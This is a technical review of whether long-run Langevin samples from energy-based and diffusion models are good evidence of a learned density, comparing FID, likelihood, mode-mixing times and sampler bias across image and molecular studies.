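Most later work on image generation has not judged models by long-run samples, because it does not need to. The model that Lee and colleagues published in October 2026 reaches an FID of 3.82 on 256 by 256 ImageNet images with 60 steps, better than several diffusion models of similar size (without the guidance that diffusion models often use). They describe their sampler as "efficient but biased". They tune the step size and the noise separately, so even an infinitely long chain would generally not sample from the model's own density. This is not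 a fault in an image generator, but it means the FID of 3.82 is not evidence about the density.

### What Hill and colleagues claim

In an appendix, Hill and colleagues say they want a model that puts most of its probability mass on realistic images, which they note is a different goal from maximising likelihood. They call long-run FID an "appropriate, if rough" measure of success. They also call realistic long-run samples a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for a valid density, and describe their own tests as "realism preservation experiments", not image generation experiments.

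One sentence in the main text calls stable sample quality "sufficient but not necessary", but the appendix correctly describes it as necessary but not sufficient. A model that had memorised a single photograph would preserve its quality forever, yet it would be a poor density model.

They also think that looking at long-run samples is currently the most effective way to study a steady state. Looking is better than FID at detecting small amounts of junk. If 1% of the mass is on obviously broken images, someone who looks through 300 independent samples has a 95% chance of finding at least one, whereas 1% of moderately wrong images barely changes FID. FID is more useful for what is hard to judge by eye, such as whether different kinds of images appear in the right proportions.

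Their strongest claim is that the likelihood of test images provides "no information" about a model's steady state. They write that the field should stop treating likelihood as a principled measure of density estimation.

### The case for likelihood

A model's average log-likelihood equals a constant, fixed by the data, minus the KL divergence from the data to the model. That divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. A perfect likelihood therefore implies a perfect density and perfect samples, while a perfect FID implies only that the features of the samples and the data have the same mean and covariance.

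The guarantee is hard to use, though, because it applies only at the optimum and the constant is unknown. The divergence is also hard to estimate. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, prove that no method can reliably tell from a finite test set which of two models has the lower KL divergence, even if it is allowed to be wrong by a constant factor. Rare events cause this problem. Suppose a model gives one real image in 100,000 a log-probability a billion nats too low. This adds 10,000 nats to the true average loss, but a test set of 10,000 images has a 90% chance of containing no such image. Comparisons based on bounded test functions, each averaged over data and model, do not have this problem. FID is closer to that kind of comparison, though the theorems do not cover it directly. The impossibility result is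 also a worst case, and I would not expect most image models to fail this badly on a few photographs.

Likelihood is also very sensitive to missing modes. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, estimated likelihoods for several small models of handwritten digits. A variational autoencoder, which is trained on a bound on the likelihood, beat a GAN of the same size by 364 nats. The GAN could not reproduce some of the digits in its training set, while the autoencoder matched them almost perfectly. Looking at samples would not have been much help, because Wu and colleagues could not see a difference in quality between samples from two GANs whose likelihoods were almost 300 nats apart.

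The same experiment shows that likelihood is bad at detecting wrong proportions. Out of 100 samples, the GAN produced 37 ones and a single two. Wu and colleagues calculate that getting a digit's share wrong by a factor of 10 lowers the log-likelihood by at most $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, so the imbalance explains almost none of the 364 nats. Similarly, in the earlier example of cats and dogs, if the data are 90% cats and the model is 50% cats, the loss is 0.37 nats, or 0.0002 bits per dimension on a small colour image. The Fréchet distance on the feature that separates them was 4.79.

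By contrast, a missing mode can lower the log-likelihood a lot while barely raising the Fréchet distance. Suppose a model omits 1% of the data and its log-density there is 1,000 nats too low. The average log-likelihood drops by 10 nats, more than twice the drop for the one-percent mixture. If the missing images sit 5 units away on one feature, the Fréchet distance is only 0.016.

It is too strong to say that likelihood in general gives "no information". Typical reported scores are much too coarse to reveal anything about junk, but likelihood does indicate whether the model covers rare kinds of real image, which long-run samples reveal little about.

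How much the junk matters depends on the use. Theis and colleagues point out that the one-percent mixture could still work well for filling in missing pixels or classifying images. Given a real image $x$, the weight on the good model's prediction is

$$\alpha = \sigma\big(\log p(x) - \log q(x) - \log 99\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. On a real photograph, $\log p(x)$ exceeds $\log q(x)$ by far more than $\log 99 \approx 4.6$, so $\alpha$ is almost exactly 1 and the static has no effect.

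That defence relies on the junk having negligible density near real images. It is less convincing for a non-convergent EBM, because chains that start at a photograph drift into the junk. Restoring a blurred picture by running a chain on such a model may produce oversaturated colours unless the measurement constrains the chain. A compression program only has to encode real images, so likelihood is the right measure for that use, and a steady state full of static adds less than seven bits per picture.

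## What have long-run FID tests found?

Hill and colleagues trained one EBM on each of three image collections and measured FID after 100,000 and 1 million Langevin steps. The scores were fairly stable, though not good by the standards of image generators. They also ran long chains on other kinds of density model, and those images became oversaturated.

### The test on three datasets

The datasets were CIFAR-10 at 32 by 32 pixels, and CelebA and ImageNet at 64 by 64. The chains started from images generated by pretrained GANs rather than from noise. SNGAN generated the images for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and the larger BigGAN generated those for ImageNet, which were shrunk to 64 by 64. These images already look fairly realistic, so the test measures whether the model's energy keeps them realistic.

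Training used a step size of 0.01. Hill and colleagues list no separate settings for the long test, so it presumably used the same ones. Over 100,000 steps, noise of that size alone would add up to a standard deviation of $0.01 \times \sqrt{100{,}000} \approx 3.2$ for each pixel value. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, that is enough to hide any picture. A chain that still shows a recognisable face after 100,000 steps does so because the energy gradient has kept counteracting the noise.

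Training also used a temperature, 0.0001 for CIFAR-10 and CelebA and 0.00001 for ImageNet, to control the strength of the gradient early on. Under the usual convention, a temperature $T$ divides the network's output $f(x)$, so the energy is $U(x) = f(x)/T$ and the gradient becomes 10,000 or 100,000 times as strong. Because the noise keeps its normal size, the chain still samples from the density with energy $f(x)/T$, and the temperature only sets the units of the network's output. Reducing the noise after training would instead make the chain sample low energies too often relative to the model's density.

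Hill and colleagues computed each FID from 5,000 images:

| Dataset | Image size | Starting images | FID at 100,000 steps | FID at 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | SNGAN | 49.2 | 51.7 |
| CelebA | 64 × 64 | SNGAN | 37.4 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 64 × 64 | BigGAN | 82.3 | 77.8 |

They describe FID as stable over long trajectories. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where it rose by 5%, but generous for CelebA, where it rose by 23%. After 1 million steps, some samples are noticeably oversaturated or distorted, but many still look reasonable and the set as a whole is varied.

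On ImageNet the score improved by about 5%, which is hard to interpret. The samples were already far from the real images at 100,000 steps, and a small drop from 82.3 could come from a change in colour or contrast that does little to make objects recognisable. Each figure is also one score from one trained model, with no measure of spread, so chance could account for some of the smaller changes.

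The individual scores are harder to judge than the trend. Using only 5,000 images inflates FID, and Hill and colleagues give no baseline score for 5,000 real images. The inflation should be similar at 100,000 and 1 million steps, so it affects the comparison between them much less than it affects each score.

### Short-run, mid-run and long-run curves

Hill and colleagues also plotted FID against the number of Langevin steps for three kinds of model, again with 5,000 samples. The curves show what happens to models that nobody trained for long chains:

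- **Short-run model.** FID improves on the generator's starting images and reaches its best value at around 250 steps. The images later become defective.
- **Mid-run model.** FID is reasonably low at around 2,000 steps, the range used for defending classifiers. Beyond that range, these images also become defective.
- **Long-run model.** On CIFAR-10, FID stays at a reasonable level over the whole trajectory.

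This is better evidence than the table alone that the long-run training worked, because the mid-run model also started from SNGAN images and its chains still became defective.

The same paper also reports an FID of 22.1 on CIFAR-10, which is not comparable with the long-run score of 49.2. The 22.1 comes from the short-run model, after 350 steps from images made by its own generator, and uses 50,000 samples instead of 5,000. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't measure how much FID worsens when a model has a realistic steady state. For the same reason, SNGAN's published scores of 21.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on CelebA, which appear in the paper's comparison of image generators, can't be subtracted from the long-run scores to find how much quality the chains lost.

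### How the training made long chains stable

The long-run models rely on the two banks of images described earlier. Fresh images wait in the first bank, which holds 1,000.

At each weight update, the training program draws one batch from each bank and runs both for 100 steps. Only the second bank's batch affects the weights. That bank holds 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for the other datasets. Once an image in the first bank has gone through 750 rounds, or 75,000 steps, it overwrites a random image in the second bank's current batch, and a new generator image replaces it in the first bank.

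These settings determine how long the chains run during training. Each time an image in the second bank is drawn, it has about a 1 in 750 chance of being replaced, so it lasts another 75,000 steps on average, for a total of about 150,000. The 100,000-step test is therefore within the length covered in training, while the 1-million-step test is almost seven times longer than that total. The longer test is more demanding, and the CelebA score got worse on it.

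With the cuts mentioned earlier, the learning rate starts at $10^{-4}$ and falls tenfold after 50,000, 75,000, 100,000 and 125,000 updates, so the second half of the 250,000 updates runs at $10^{-8}$. When Hill and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 training without these cuts, chains of 100,000 steps that began at real images no longer stayed realistic, even though the training still used two banks.

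The low learning rate may matter more than the second bank. Hill and colleagues mention that their simpler mid-run method, which keeps a single bank, can also give stable chains for at least 50,000 steps if it replaces images rarely enough.

Even with both measures, chains of 1 million steps or more still tended to oversaturate, though less than usual. Hill and colleagues therefore added two fixed terms to the energy:

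$$U(x) = U'(x;\theta) + U'(x;\theta_0) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x\|^2.$$

The first term is the network being trained. The second is an EBM trained beforehand with shorter chains, whose weights $\theta_0$ stay frozen. The third is a Gaussian term that pulls every pixel value towards zero and discourages values far outside the normal range.

The frozen model supplies the rough shape of the landscape, including realistic basins, but samples leak from these into oversaturated ones. On its own, it would push images to extreme colours well before they reached the second bank. The network in training has to counteract this push, so it learns to stop this leakage. Hill and colleagues compare this to residual networks, whose layers learn a correction to their input instead of a whole new output.

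Both terms belong to the model's energy, so the chains still sample from its own density. But the Gaussian term directly penalises extreme pixel values, the most visible failure of long chains, so the absence of garish colours is weaker evidence that the network has put the rest of its mass in the right place. Hill and colleagues say that the two terms together help significantly, but they give no FID for models without them, or for the model without learning-rate cuts, so their results don't show how much each part contributes to the stability.

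### Long chains on other kinds of model

To test whether the problem was specific to EBMs, Hill and colleagues ran chains on three other density models of CIFAR-10, including Glow, the normalising flow whose oversaturated images came up earlier. They got equivalent results at several temperatures close to 1.

The second was a score model, which learns the score, the gradient of the log-density $\nabla \log p(x)$, directly at a series of noise levels. Langevin dynamics requires only this gradient, so training involves neither computing an energy nor running a Markov chain. Hill and colleagues ran Langevin dynamics from natural images using the score at the smallest noise level, 0.01. The images quickly drifted towards saturation, and an image classifier's accuracy on them dropped sharply.

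The score model outputs a vector for each image, and these vectors are not guaranteed to be the gradient of any energy. If they are not, the model's chains may settle into a steady state, but that state does not correspond to a density the model has assigned. The drift still shows that the learned gradients are wrong somewhere along the way, because a chain that started from real images and followed the exact score would stay realistic.

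The third was a recovery-likelihood model, a chain of EBMs trained at several noise levels. Its samples were also oversaturated after 100,000 steps at the lowest noise level, starting from real images. Hill and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Aurelien Decelle, Cyril Furtlehner and Beatriz Seoane as evidence of the same misaligned landscapes in restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of EBM with a layer of hidden variables.

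They judged the flow and recovery-likelihood chains by eye, and the score model by its pictures and the classifier's accuracy, so none of the three has a long-run FID. They argue that EBMs have an advantage here because their training includes sampling, whereas flows and score models never run a chain in training, so nothing corrects where a chain would end up.

Hill and colleagues conclude from these experiments that, as far as they know, only EBMs can learn a well-formed energy landscape for complex data that also allows efficient sampling. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one model of each kind, but the results do show that the failure also occurs in other kinds of models.

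### The dispute over a 100,000-step result

Gao, Song and colleagues (2020) had introduced the recovery-likelihood model in *Learning Energy-Based Models by Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* and reported the opposite finding about long chains. They trained energies for a series of increasingly noisy versions of the data. To generate an image, they started from pure noise and, at each noise level, sampled a slightly cleaner image $x$ given the noisier image $\tilde{x}$ from the level above.

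The distribution at each step, leaving out a small rescaling, is

$$p(x \mid \tilde{x}) \propto \exp\left(-U(x) - \frac{\|\tilde{x}-x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise between the two levels. The second term works like a tether that keeps $x$ close to $\tilde{x}$. When $\sigma$ is small, this distribution is almost a single Gaussian, even if $U$ itself has thousands of separate basins. Sampling from it is therefore much easier than sampling from the model's own density.

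Gao and colleagues trained two versions on CIFAR-10. The version with six noise levels used 30 Langevin steps per level and gave their main FID result of 9.58. They used the other, with 1,000 levels, for the long-run test. At each level they drew one sample from the Gaussian approximation and then switched to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an MCMC method that makes longer moves by simulating an object sliding over the energy surface. They adjusted its step size to keep the acceptance rate between 60% and 90%.

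A run with 100 steps at each of the 1,000 levels, or 100,000 steps in all, had an FID of 24.89. With one step per level, the FID was 25.12. Both scores are based on 50,000 images, so they are not comparable with Hill and colleagues' 49.2 either. A second sampler also gave realistic images and a stable FID after 100,000 steps. Gao and colleagues took the results as a sign that the learned energies were valid.

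Hill and colleagues called the experiment "very misleading" because, in their view, it ran 100 steps on each of 1,000 different conditional models rather than a single chain of 100,000 steps. They said a proper test would run 100,000 steps on just one of those models. Gao and colleagues had openly stated that they used 100 steps per level, so the dispute is about what the result means.

The tether limits how far an error in the gradient of $U$ can move the image. Suppose the gradient is wrong by $e$ in some direction. With the tether, the centre of the conditional distribution is at about $\tilde{x} - \sigma^2\nabla U(\tilde{x})$, so the error shifts it by $\sigma^2 e$, however many steps are run. Without the tether, each Langevin step moves the image by a further $\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}e$, and the error accumulates unless another part of the energy counteracts it. If $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$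 are both 0.01, the error moves the tethered image by $0.0001e$, while 100,000 untethered steps can move it by $5e$, or 50,000 times as far.

Hill and colleagues are right that the experiment gives little information about where probability mass lies under the energy for clean images. But it does show that the model has what an image generator needs. The 1,000 conditional distributions fit together well enough to turn noise into realistic images, and sampling each of them more thoroughly does not spoil the result.

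Hill and colleagues' own evidence against the 1,000-level model is indirect. They ran the six-level model for 100,000 steps because the code for the 1,000-level one had not been released. They argued that the 1,000-level model was equivalent to an energy-based form of the score model that had already failed, and said they strongly believed it would fail too. The prediction is reasonable, but they did not test it.

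The test they recommend might also be too easy for the 1,000-level model, whose noise levels are much closer together, making the tether much tighter. A 100,000-step chain on one of its conditional distributions could stay near its starting image even if the underlying density were badly wrong. A more revealing test would remove the tether, start from real images and use only the energy of the lowest noise level. Neither group reports running such a test.

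As a further argument, Gao and colleagues used their samples to estimate the normalising constant, and got similar values from runs with different numbers of steps. The estimate gave a likelihood of 3.18 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 3.35 for Glow. They advise taking the figure "with a grain of salt", since their method tends to underestimate the constant, which makes the likelihood look better than it is. Even an exact figure would not settle the dispute, because a likelihood at this precision cannot show whether the model puts probability mass in the wrong places.

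### Newer energy-based models

EBMs have since become much better image generators, but their headline FIDs come from ordinary sampling runs. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a leading example, builds on the six-level method. At each level, a second network proposes a cleaner image and the EBM refines it with 15 Langevin steps, for a total of 90. The standard model scored 4.31 on CIFAR-10 and a larger one scored 3.68.

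Zhu and colleagues wanted to use fewer steps, and the standard model still had an FID of 4.58 with 48 steps and 5.37 with 30. Their main text gives no FID for a long chain. They also use the energy at the lowest noise level to detect unfamiliar images, and it separates CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.84. This is evidence that the energy ranks those two kinds of image usefully, but it doesn't show whether the steady state is right, because the AUROC depends on the energies of supplied images and not on where a long chain would end up.

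The model in *Energy Matching* (Balcerak, Amiranashvili and colleagues, 2025) is a more natural candidate for a long-run test because it has one energy for all noise levels and no tether. The network first learns a landscape whose slope carries noise to images in nearly straight lines. Contrastive training with 200-step Langevin chains then shapes the area around the data into basins that should match the data density. The model reaches an FID of 3.34 on CIFAR-10 with 325 solver steps.

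Balcerak and colleagues also ran a small version of the long-run test by continuing to sample after the images had reached the data, at about time 1 (one unit of time is 100 sampling steps). For a network trained only in the first phase, FID then got sharply worse, because nothing held the images in place. With both phases of training, FID levelled off by time 3.25.

That plateau is encouraging, but it covers few steps by the standards of long-run sampling. In terms of the energy that defines the density, each noisy step is equivalent to a Langevin step of size $\sqrt{2 \times 0.01 \times 0.01} \approx 0.014$. The 225 steps between time 1 and time 3.25 therefore equal about 450 steps at Hill and colleagues' step size, assuming both use the same scale for pixel values. Matching a 100,000-step test would take about 50,000 steps, up to a sampling time of about 500. Balcerak and colleagues report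 no chain of that length, although their model could be run that long without changes.

Long-run FID fits less well with *Equilibrium Matching* (Wang and Du, 2025). The method trains a network to learn a field of gradients that shrinks to zero at real images, then generates images by gradient descent. The descent adds no noise, so the images move towards points where the gradient vanishes instead of spreading out according to a density. With 250 steps, the FID on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels is 1.90, and the FID on CIFAR-10 is 3.32.

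Wang and Du also chose how steep to make the field. They tried several rules for how fast the gradient should fall off near the data and kept the one with the best FID. The resulting gradient is four times as strong as in the basic version. If the field is treated as the gradient of an energy $U(x)$, training does not ensure that $\exp(-U(x))$ matches the data's density, even with a perfect network. A poor long-run FID would therefore be unsurprising and would not contradict their claims about image generation.

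Wang and Du tested a Langevin sampler whose noise changes during the run. On a smaller ImageNet model, it had an FID of 21.11 with 10,000 images, against 20.42 for plain gradient descent. In another test, they kept updating each image until its gradient was small. These runs averaged 657 network evaluations and had an FID of 36.0, compared with 36.4 for a fixed 250 evaluations. Neither test is close to long-run length, and Wang and Du report no long-run FID.

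These newer results leave open whether the steady states are realistic. A low FID after 90 or 325 steps does not help to answer that question, as the short-run curves from 2022 show.

Yu, OuYang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences*, point out that a separate generative model can draw the samples, so the EBM can specialise in density estimation. They identify a weakness in training methods that learn an energy by comparing nearby points, including score matching. To learn the density of one mode relative to another, these methods have to add up many small differences along a path between the modes. If the path crosses a region with almost no data, the differences there are unreliable, and so is the total.

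Yu and colleagues show the problem on one-dimensional data with two humps. As the humps move apart, the error of the method based on nearby points grows, even when it trains on many noise levels. Their alternative compares points that differ in both position and noise level, so the path can go through noisier versions of the data, where the humps merge. Its error in this test was close to zero.

An energy with this weakness could have the right shape within each mode but the wrong balance between modes. Long-run FID can miss this error if the chains never cross from one mode to another.

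## Can long-run samples mislead about the density?

A model with a badly wrong density can pass the test, because chains that start from realistic images may never leave the modes they started in. Sampler errors can also make a model with an accurate density fail.

### Chains that stay where they start

In the earlier example, 90% of real images are cats and 10% are dogs. If long chains never cross between the two modes, a model that wrongly gives the animals equal mass scores 0 on the feature that separates them when its chains start from real photographs. A model with the right proportions scores 4.79 when its chains start from the output of a generator that makes as many dogs as cats.

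If chains don't cross from one kind of picture to another, the test checks the model only for realism, and the starting images determine the proportions of each kind. Hill and colleagues don't report checking whether their chains cross, so their scores may partly reflect the proportions produced by the GANs that supplied the starting images.

How long a crossing takes depends mainly on the height of the energy barrier. For a Langevin chain in one dimension, a formula that the physicist Hendrik Kramers derived in 1940 gives the average wait, in steps, as roughly

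$$N \approx \frac{4\pi}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{ab}}\;e^{\Delta U}.$$

Here $\Delta U$ is the energy at the top of the barrier minus the energy at the bottom of the basin, and $a$ and $b$ are the curvatures of the energy at those two points. With a step size of 0.01 and curvatures of 100, which correspond to a basin and a barrier each about 0.1 wide, the waits are:

| Barrier height | Average steps to cross |
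|---|---|
| 5 | 190,000 |
| 10 | 28 million |
| 20 | 600 billion |

A million-step run would typically cross the barrier of 5 several times but almost certainly never cross the barrier of 20. In thousands of dimensions, the chain also has to find a low point in the barrier, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the problem as significantly worse in high dimensions. More elaborate samplers don't remove the problem. *Time-complexity of sampling from a multimodal distribution using sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) reports that Langevin sampling, its Metropolis-adjusted version and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo all become extremely slow as the modes get farther apart.

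Nijkamp and colleagues rely on the starting images to cover the modes. This is a reasonable defence of using unmixed chains to study the shape of each mode, but not of using them to estimate how much mass each mode has, because the proportions of starting images in the modes match the model's only if the model already has the right proportions.

### Energies that are right only within each mode

Zhang, Tan and Ou (2023) showed in *Persistently Trained, Diffusion-assisted Energy-based Models* that ordinary persistent training can produce this kind of false pass. Their simplest dataset had 1,000 numbers, 750 drawn from a Gaussian centered at −2 and 250 from one centered at 2, both with standard deviation 0.1. They trained an EBM with a bank of 1,000 stored samples, using 10 Langevin steps with the Metropolis–Hastings correction at each update.

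The stored samples kept the data's 3:1 ratio, and so did long chains started from real data. But the learned energy was substantially higher at −2 than at 2, so the model favoured the mode with a quarter of the data. The energy at −2 was higher even than at 1, where there is no data. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training five times, some runs favoured one mode and some the other. Only the samples from chains started from random noise showed any sign of the problem, since they reached both modes in proportions other than 3:1.

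The reason is that Langevin dynamics uses only the gradient of the energy. Let the data density be a mixture $\pi p_1 + (1-\pi)p_2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ occupy separate regions, and define

$$U(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_1(x) + c_1 & \text{in region 1,}\\ -\log p_2(x) + c_2 & \text{in region 2.}\end{cases}$$

The ratio of the model's mass in the two regions is $e^{-c_1} : e^{-c_2}$. But the constants have zero gradient, so they don't affect how a chain moves inside either region. Given the same starting points and random numbers, a model with the right constants and one with the wrong constants produce identical samples, and therefore get the same FID and the same value of any other score computed from those samples.

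In the 3:1 example, the correct value of $c_1 - c_2$ is $-\log 3$, or about −1.1. If training leaves this difference at 3, the model puts about 5% of its mass around −2 instead of 75%.

For the same reason, training cannot correct the constants. It stops when the stored samples match the data on average, and they already do. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the density between the regions is exactly zero, the sampler leaves the data distribution unchanged for every choice of constants. Their argument for low but nonzero density is informal. But in their example, the midpoint is 20 standard deviations from each mode, which makes the true barrier about 200 units high. By Kramers's formula, a crossing would take more than $10^{80}$ steps.

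Long-run samples can miss junk images in the same way. A model might put 99% of its mass in an oversaturated region behind a barrier that no chain crossed during training, and long test chains started from realistic images would not reach it either.

### Rings and digits

Zhang and colleagues next used 50,000 points on four concentric rings with radii from 1 to 4. They ran 10,000 chains of 100,000 steps, starting from real data, on models trained in different ways. The persistently trained model kept these samples on the rings, but it gave higher energy, and so lower density, to the ring at radius 2 than to the empty gap at 3.5. When its chains started from noise, they barely reached the outermost ring. Models whose training chains started from noise, always or 5% of the time, generated good samples from noise, but their long-run samples collapsed towards the outermost ring.

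On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the team ran chains for up to 500,000 steps and judged the results by eye. When training included 5% noise restarts, most chains that began at other digits ended as ones. The persistent model's digits stayed recognisable but became badly twisted.

In long chains on MNIST, a version of Gao and colleagues' recovery-likelihood model kept the digits but added scattered specks. The chains started from real images and used only the energy at the lowest noise level, so this is close to the untethered test that would help settle the dispute over recovery likelihood. It is weak evidence about photographs, however, because MNIST digits are much simpler and the chains did not use the same energy scale as training. They omitted a factor by which the released training code multiplies the energy gradient.

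### Connecting the modes through noise

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is to train one energy $U(x,t)$ on clean and noisy images together. The label $t$ runs from 0 for clean images to 50 for almost pure noise in the image experiments. Their sampler alternates between two moves. It first runs Langevin steps, with the accept-or-reject correction, at the image's current noise level. It then draws a new level with probability

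$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-U(x,t))}{\sum_k \exp(-U(x,k))}.$$

An image can drift up to noise levels where the digits merge and come back down as a different digit. Training compares the model's images with real ones at every noise level, so the noisy levels also help determine the relative energies of the clean modes.

On the rings, this model's energies matched across all four modes. On digits, it was the only model that gave satisfactory samples both from noise and from long runs started at real images. But its ordinary long-run samples stayed close to the images they started from, whereas a chain that mixed would have turned some threes into sevens. Even the best model therefore passed the long-run test without evidence that its proportions were right.

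The evidence for better alignment comes instead from detecting unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and used its density to tell clothing from three kinds of handwriting. The AUROC scores were:

| Model | Digits (MNIST) | Letters (EMNIST) | Japanese characters (KMNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-assisted EBM | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
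| Persistent EBM | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| EBM with 5% noise restarts | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Recovery likelihood | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Glow | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Diffusion model | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The gain over ordinary persistent training is clear for digits and tiny for letters. Precision-recall scores are more mixed, and when clothing is the class to be detected, the ordinary persistent model scores higher on letters (0.87 against 0.71). These scores also test the mass in each mode only indirectly, because a model can rank clothing above handwriting and still divide its mass badly between shirts and shoes.

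The method also takes a lot of computation. Generating 100 images took an average of about 274,000 Langevin steps for clothing and 724,000 for digits. Zhang and colleagues tried it only on small greyscale images.

### When the sampler distorts the density

Langevin steps without the accept-or-reject correction inflate the variance, as the standard Gaussian showed earlier. How much depends on the step size relative to the width of the density. For a Gaussian $N(0,s^2)$, the variance settles at

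$$V = \frac{s^2}{1 - \varepsilon^2/(4s^2)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the variance is 7% too large when $s = 0.02$, 33% too large when $s = 0.01$ and more than three times too large when $s = 0.006$. When $\varepsilon$ reaches $2s$, which here happens at $s = 0.005$, each step takes the chain at least as far past the centre as it was before, and the chain diverges. Even a model with a perfect density would then produce unrealistic samples.

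Images have directions this narrow. In a patch of clear sky, neighbouring pixels may differ only by the small random noise that researchers add to whole-number pixel values. On a scale from −1 to 1, that noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0023, so a step size of 0.01 is more than twice the limit for a model that has learned the noise exactly.

This problem affects Hill and colleagues' work less. Their long-run training settings list a "data epsilon" of 0.02, presumably extra Gaussian noise on the training images. The narrowest direction should therefore have a width of about 0.02, and the error should be about 7%.

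The same error can also hide a wrong density. An EBM trained with an uncorrected sampler learns an energy whose samples match the data, so its actual density has to be narrower than the data's to compensate for the sampler's added spread. In the Gaussian case with $\varepsilon = s$, the model learns half the correct variance and the sampler doubles it, so long-run samples from the same sampler match the data perfectly. At Hill and colleagues' ratio of $\varepsilon = s/2$, the learned variance is about 93% of the correct one, a much smaller error.

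A bumpy energy can also make an accurate density model fail the test. Take an energy that is correct except for a ripple of height 0.01 and wavelength 0.0001. The ripple changes the density by about 1%, but its gradient reaches about 630. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it moves the chain by up to 0.03 per step, three times the size of the Langevin noise, in an effectively random direction. The chain behaves as though the noise had about six times its proper variance. The example is artificial, but Yu and colleagues warn that their training method can recover energies accurately and still learn the gradients poorly. They call for samplers that work better with noisy gradients.

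A sampler with the wrong amount of noise has a more predictable error. If each step is $x - \alpha\nabla U + \beta z$, then for small steps the steady state is proportional to $\exp(-2\alpha U/\beta^2)$. Halving $\beta$ from its correct level without changing $\alpha$ makes the chain sample from the fourth power of the density, which exaggerates its peaks. Lee and colleagues' sampler has this error, so a longer run would generally test a power of their model's density.

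### The exact-sampling objection

Glow makes it possible to separate the sampler's errors from the model's. It converts Gaussian noise into an image with an invertible network, so each draw is an exact sample from its density, apart from rounding. If Glow put most of its mass on oversaturated images, most of its draws would be oversaturated.

Hill and colleagues inferred from long chains that Glow puts probability mass in the wrong places, but they did not compare the chains with exact draws from Glow. If 10,000 draws at full temperature contained no oversaturated images, the share of Glow's mass on such images would very likely be below 0.03%. Glow's mass would then not explain where the chains went.

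The step size could make long-run samples misleading, given the narrow directions in image data. Hill and colleagues do not report a step size for their Glow chains, and trying several temperatures close to 1, as they did, would not rule out this error. Numerical problems could also be a cause. Zhang and colleagues had to add Gaussian noise to their training images because Glow otherwise gave infinite or undefined likelihoods for some test images.

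Accurate chains could also mislead. Real photographs are not samples from Glow, so a chain started from one may move into a nearby basin that holds very little of Glow's mass and stay there. The drift would then show that Glow's density does not match the data, as Hill and colleagues concluded, but not that most of its mass lies on oversaturated images.

A researcher can tell these explanations apart by starting the chains from Glow's exact draws. These already follow the steady state, so an accurate sampler leaves their distribution unchanged, whether or not the chains mix. If FID between the draws before and after a long run is higher than FID between two fresh sets of draws, the sampler or the arithmetic is inaccurate. EBMs don't provide exact draws, but a researcher could first use a flow trained on the same images to choose a safe step size.

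### Evidence from molecules

Researchers who model molecules have made the most direct comparisons between a model's ordinary samples and samples from long runs on its energy. They have long physical simulations to use as a reference, and they need the energy itself to run new simulations.

Plainer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Sampling and Simulation*, trained diffusion models whose network outputs an energy at every noise level. Such a model can generate a molecular shape by starting from noise and removing it level by level, or its energy at the lowest noise level can drive a long Langevin simulation. On data from a mixture of two Gaussians, samples generated by denoising recovered both modes, but the lowest-level energy had a third mode absent from the data and divided the mass between modes incorrectly.

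The team then tested alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that they reduced to five atoms. They started from 100 known shapes and simulated about 600 million steps in all. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the reference, which is 0 for identical distributions, on the two angles that describe the molecule's shape:

| Model | Ordinary samples | Long simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion model | 0.0081 | 0.0695 |
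| Same model, simulated at a slightly higher noise level | 0.0081 | 0.0158 |
| With a consistency penalty | 0.0084 | 0.0088 |
| With the penalty and separate networks for different noise levels | 0.0079 | 0.0086 |

The standard model's simulation completely missed a rare shape of the molecule, even when it started there. Slow mixing cannot explain this, because the chains left the shape they started in. A penalty that makes the energies at neighbouring noise levels agree with the equation for how noise spreads a density nearly closed the gap. Simulating at a higher noise level also helped but distorted the molecule's bond lengths.

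Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Energy Consistency Enables Reliable Coarse-Grained Molecular Dynamics from Diffusion Models*, explain why a model can do well on one test and badly on the other. They prove that the KL divergence from the data to the density of the lowest-level energy satisfies

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \le E_{\text{space}} + E_{\text{time}}.$$

$E_{\text{space}}$ measures the error in the energy's gradient with respect to the molecule's shape. $E_{\text{time}}$ measures the error in how the log-density at a fixed shape changes with the noise level. Ordinary generation depends only on the gradients, and standard training controls only the gradients. Training both terms directly reduced the errors in the probabilities of the main folded and unfolded states to less than 1 kcal/mol on four small proteins. (At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol still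 makes the ratio between two states wrong by a factor of about five.)

In the same experiments, Nie and colleagues counted a simulation as stable until some bond length was off by more than 0.5 ångström, much like checking whether a generated face still looks like a face. The standard diffusion model passed this test over long simulations of these proteins, even though the proportions of different shapes were substantially wrong. Plainer and colleagues' method got better proportions, but its simulations of the larger proteins broke down much earlier.

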